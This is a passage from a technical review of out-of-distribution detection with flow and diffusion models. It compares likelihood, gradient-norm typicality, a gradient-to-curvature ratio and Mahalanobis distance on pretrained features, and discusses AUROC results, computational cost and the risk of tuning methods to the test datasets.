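The likelihood and the gradient norm fail on opposite kinds of damage, and the combined distance works on both. A second flow, which models the fine detail of an image given a blurred copy, raised the average to 74.9. On damaged ImageNet photographs, the combined distance averaged 64.5 with Glow and 72.3 with the second flow.

However, it is unclear how much the gradient contributed, because the combined distance also makes the likelihood two-sided and the paper doesn't report the effect of that change alone. The paper uses "typicality" to mean the gradient norm. The rule of thumb for flow models predicts that two-sided thresholding of the likelihood alone would score about 90 on severe blur and 96 on changed contrast, higher than the combined distance did. Bomatter and colleagues measured an average of 69 for ordinary typicality on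 CIFAR-10-C, though with a different kind of flow.

### The ratio of gradient to curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, add the curvature of the log-density. For any well-behaved density p, the average squared norm of the gradient equals the average curvature when both averages are over samples from p. They therefore compute the ratio

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = −Tr ∇² log p(x)

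and expect values near 1 for typical inputs. In the example with coarse and fine values, T is 1 for familiar images, give or take about 0.04, and 0.66 for the image with high contrast and little detail. If all values have the same standard deviation σ, however, T reduces to ‖x‖²/(dσ²), which contains the same information as the log-likelihood.

A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log-density at several levels of added noise, so it can provide the ratio without computing the full likelihood. In practice the ratio is not always near 1 for familiar images, and the method fits a kernel density estimator to the ratios of those images. The 2025 experiments used the same diffusion model, trained on CelebA, whichever dataset counted as familiar, and computed the ratio at two noise levels. The method's average AUROC over nine pairs of datasets was 89.2. According to figures that Barkley and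 colleagues took from earlier work, the averages on the same pairs were 92.8 for density-of-states estimation, 83.2 for typicality and 60.1 for WAIC.

The same team later applied the ratio to the internal features of large pretrained networks instead of to pixels. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) trained a small diffusion model on features from DINOv3, an image network trained on unlabeled pictures. They compared the ratio with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from the average of the familiar ones, allowing for correlations. The comparison used ImageNet-200, on which Järve and colleagues' diffusion likelihood had performed poorly, and SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of images from classes outside ImageNet-200.

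| Training data→OOD data | Ratio, small DINOv3 | Mahalanobis, small DINOv3 | Ratio, large DINOv3 | Mahalanobis, large DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 99.4 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200→SSB-hard | 61.7 | 71.4 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200→NINCO | 61.2 | 70.0 | 91.0 | 90.8 |

On CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, both methods reach about 97 with the large network, whereas the likelihood, WAIC, typicality and density-of-states estimation all stayed below 60 with Glow. The best earlier result that Barkley and colleagues list for this pair is 83.0, from an energy-based model of pixels. But the Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to a one-sided likelihood threshold for a single Gaussian fitted to the features, since the squared distance equals −2 times the log-density plus a constant. Thresholding the likelihood, the oldest rule in the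 field, therefore does as well as a refined measure of typicality once the features are good enough. Most of the improvement comes from the pretrained network, as it did in Kim and Yoon's experiments with added noise. The network was also trained on far more images than a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so the comparison with earlier scores is uneven.

### The costs of more statistics

Theory offers little guidance on which statistics to choose. Morningstar and colleagues derive a bound meant to show which statistics best capture typicality, but its values for several statistics were indistinguishable, so they used them all. They argue that extra statistics do little harm. In a simulation on Fashion-MNIST→MNIST, adding 10,000 columns of random numbers lowered the AUROC by only about one point.

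That pair was almost perfectly separated to begin with. Suppose instead that the summed log-densities of familiar and unfamiliar images differ by one nat on average and each have a variance of 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 84. Each useless statistic adds 0.5 to the variance, so ten of them would lower the AUROC to 62. On hard pairs such as CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, carelessly chosen statistics could easily hide the difference between the datasets.

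The methods vary widely in how much computation they need. Density-of-states estimation reuses quantities that the model computes anyway. Gradient methods need a backward pass through the network for every image scored, and the score test also needs one for every training image, which Bergamin and colleagues processed one at a time. For a diffusion model, Dauncey and colleagues estimated that gradients of the full likelihood bound would take about a minute per image, so they used a single noise step instead. The 2026 ratio is much faster, adding about 5.4 milliseconds per input on one graphics card when it runs on features from the language model Qwen3-4B.

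Gradients also depend on details of training that the likelihood does not reflect. Bergamin and colleagues compared two saved versions of the same Glow model, both at 3.62 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The score test's AUROC on SVHN was 79.4 with one version and 68.9 with the other, while the typicality test's AUROC changed by about one point.

The more choices a method offers, the easier it is to tune it to the test datasets. Barkley and colleagues measured this risk in their 2025 paper on the curvature ratio. With one noise level fixed in advance, the ratio scored 77.4 on CIFAR-10→SVHN and 46.0 on CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100. Choosing the best level for each pair after seeing the results raised these scores to 96.4 and 76.8. They label the higher scores unattainable in practice, but a researcher who tried many statistics on the usual pairs and published the best would inflate the scores in the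 same way without such a warning. For the 2026 version, they chose the noise level on a single pair, SVHN against CelebA, and kept it for all the other tests.

Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof also covers combinations of statistics, because one can group inputs by their values on all the statistics at once. Adding statistics can reduce the range of out-of-distribution data that a test misses, but good results on a few familiar pairs of datasets don't show what it still misses.

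How the images are prepared can matter more than which score is used. Bergamin and colleagues shrank CelebA photographs to 32 by 32 pixels in several ways and tested them on a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The combined test scored 54.0 and the plain likelihood 53.4 with bilinear interpolation, which averages neighboring pixels. With nearest-neighbor interpolation, which keeps single pixels and leaves sharper edges, they scored 93.9 and 93.6.
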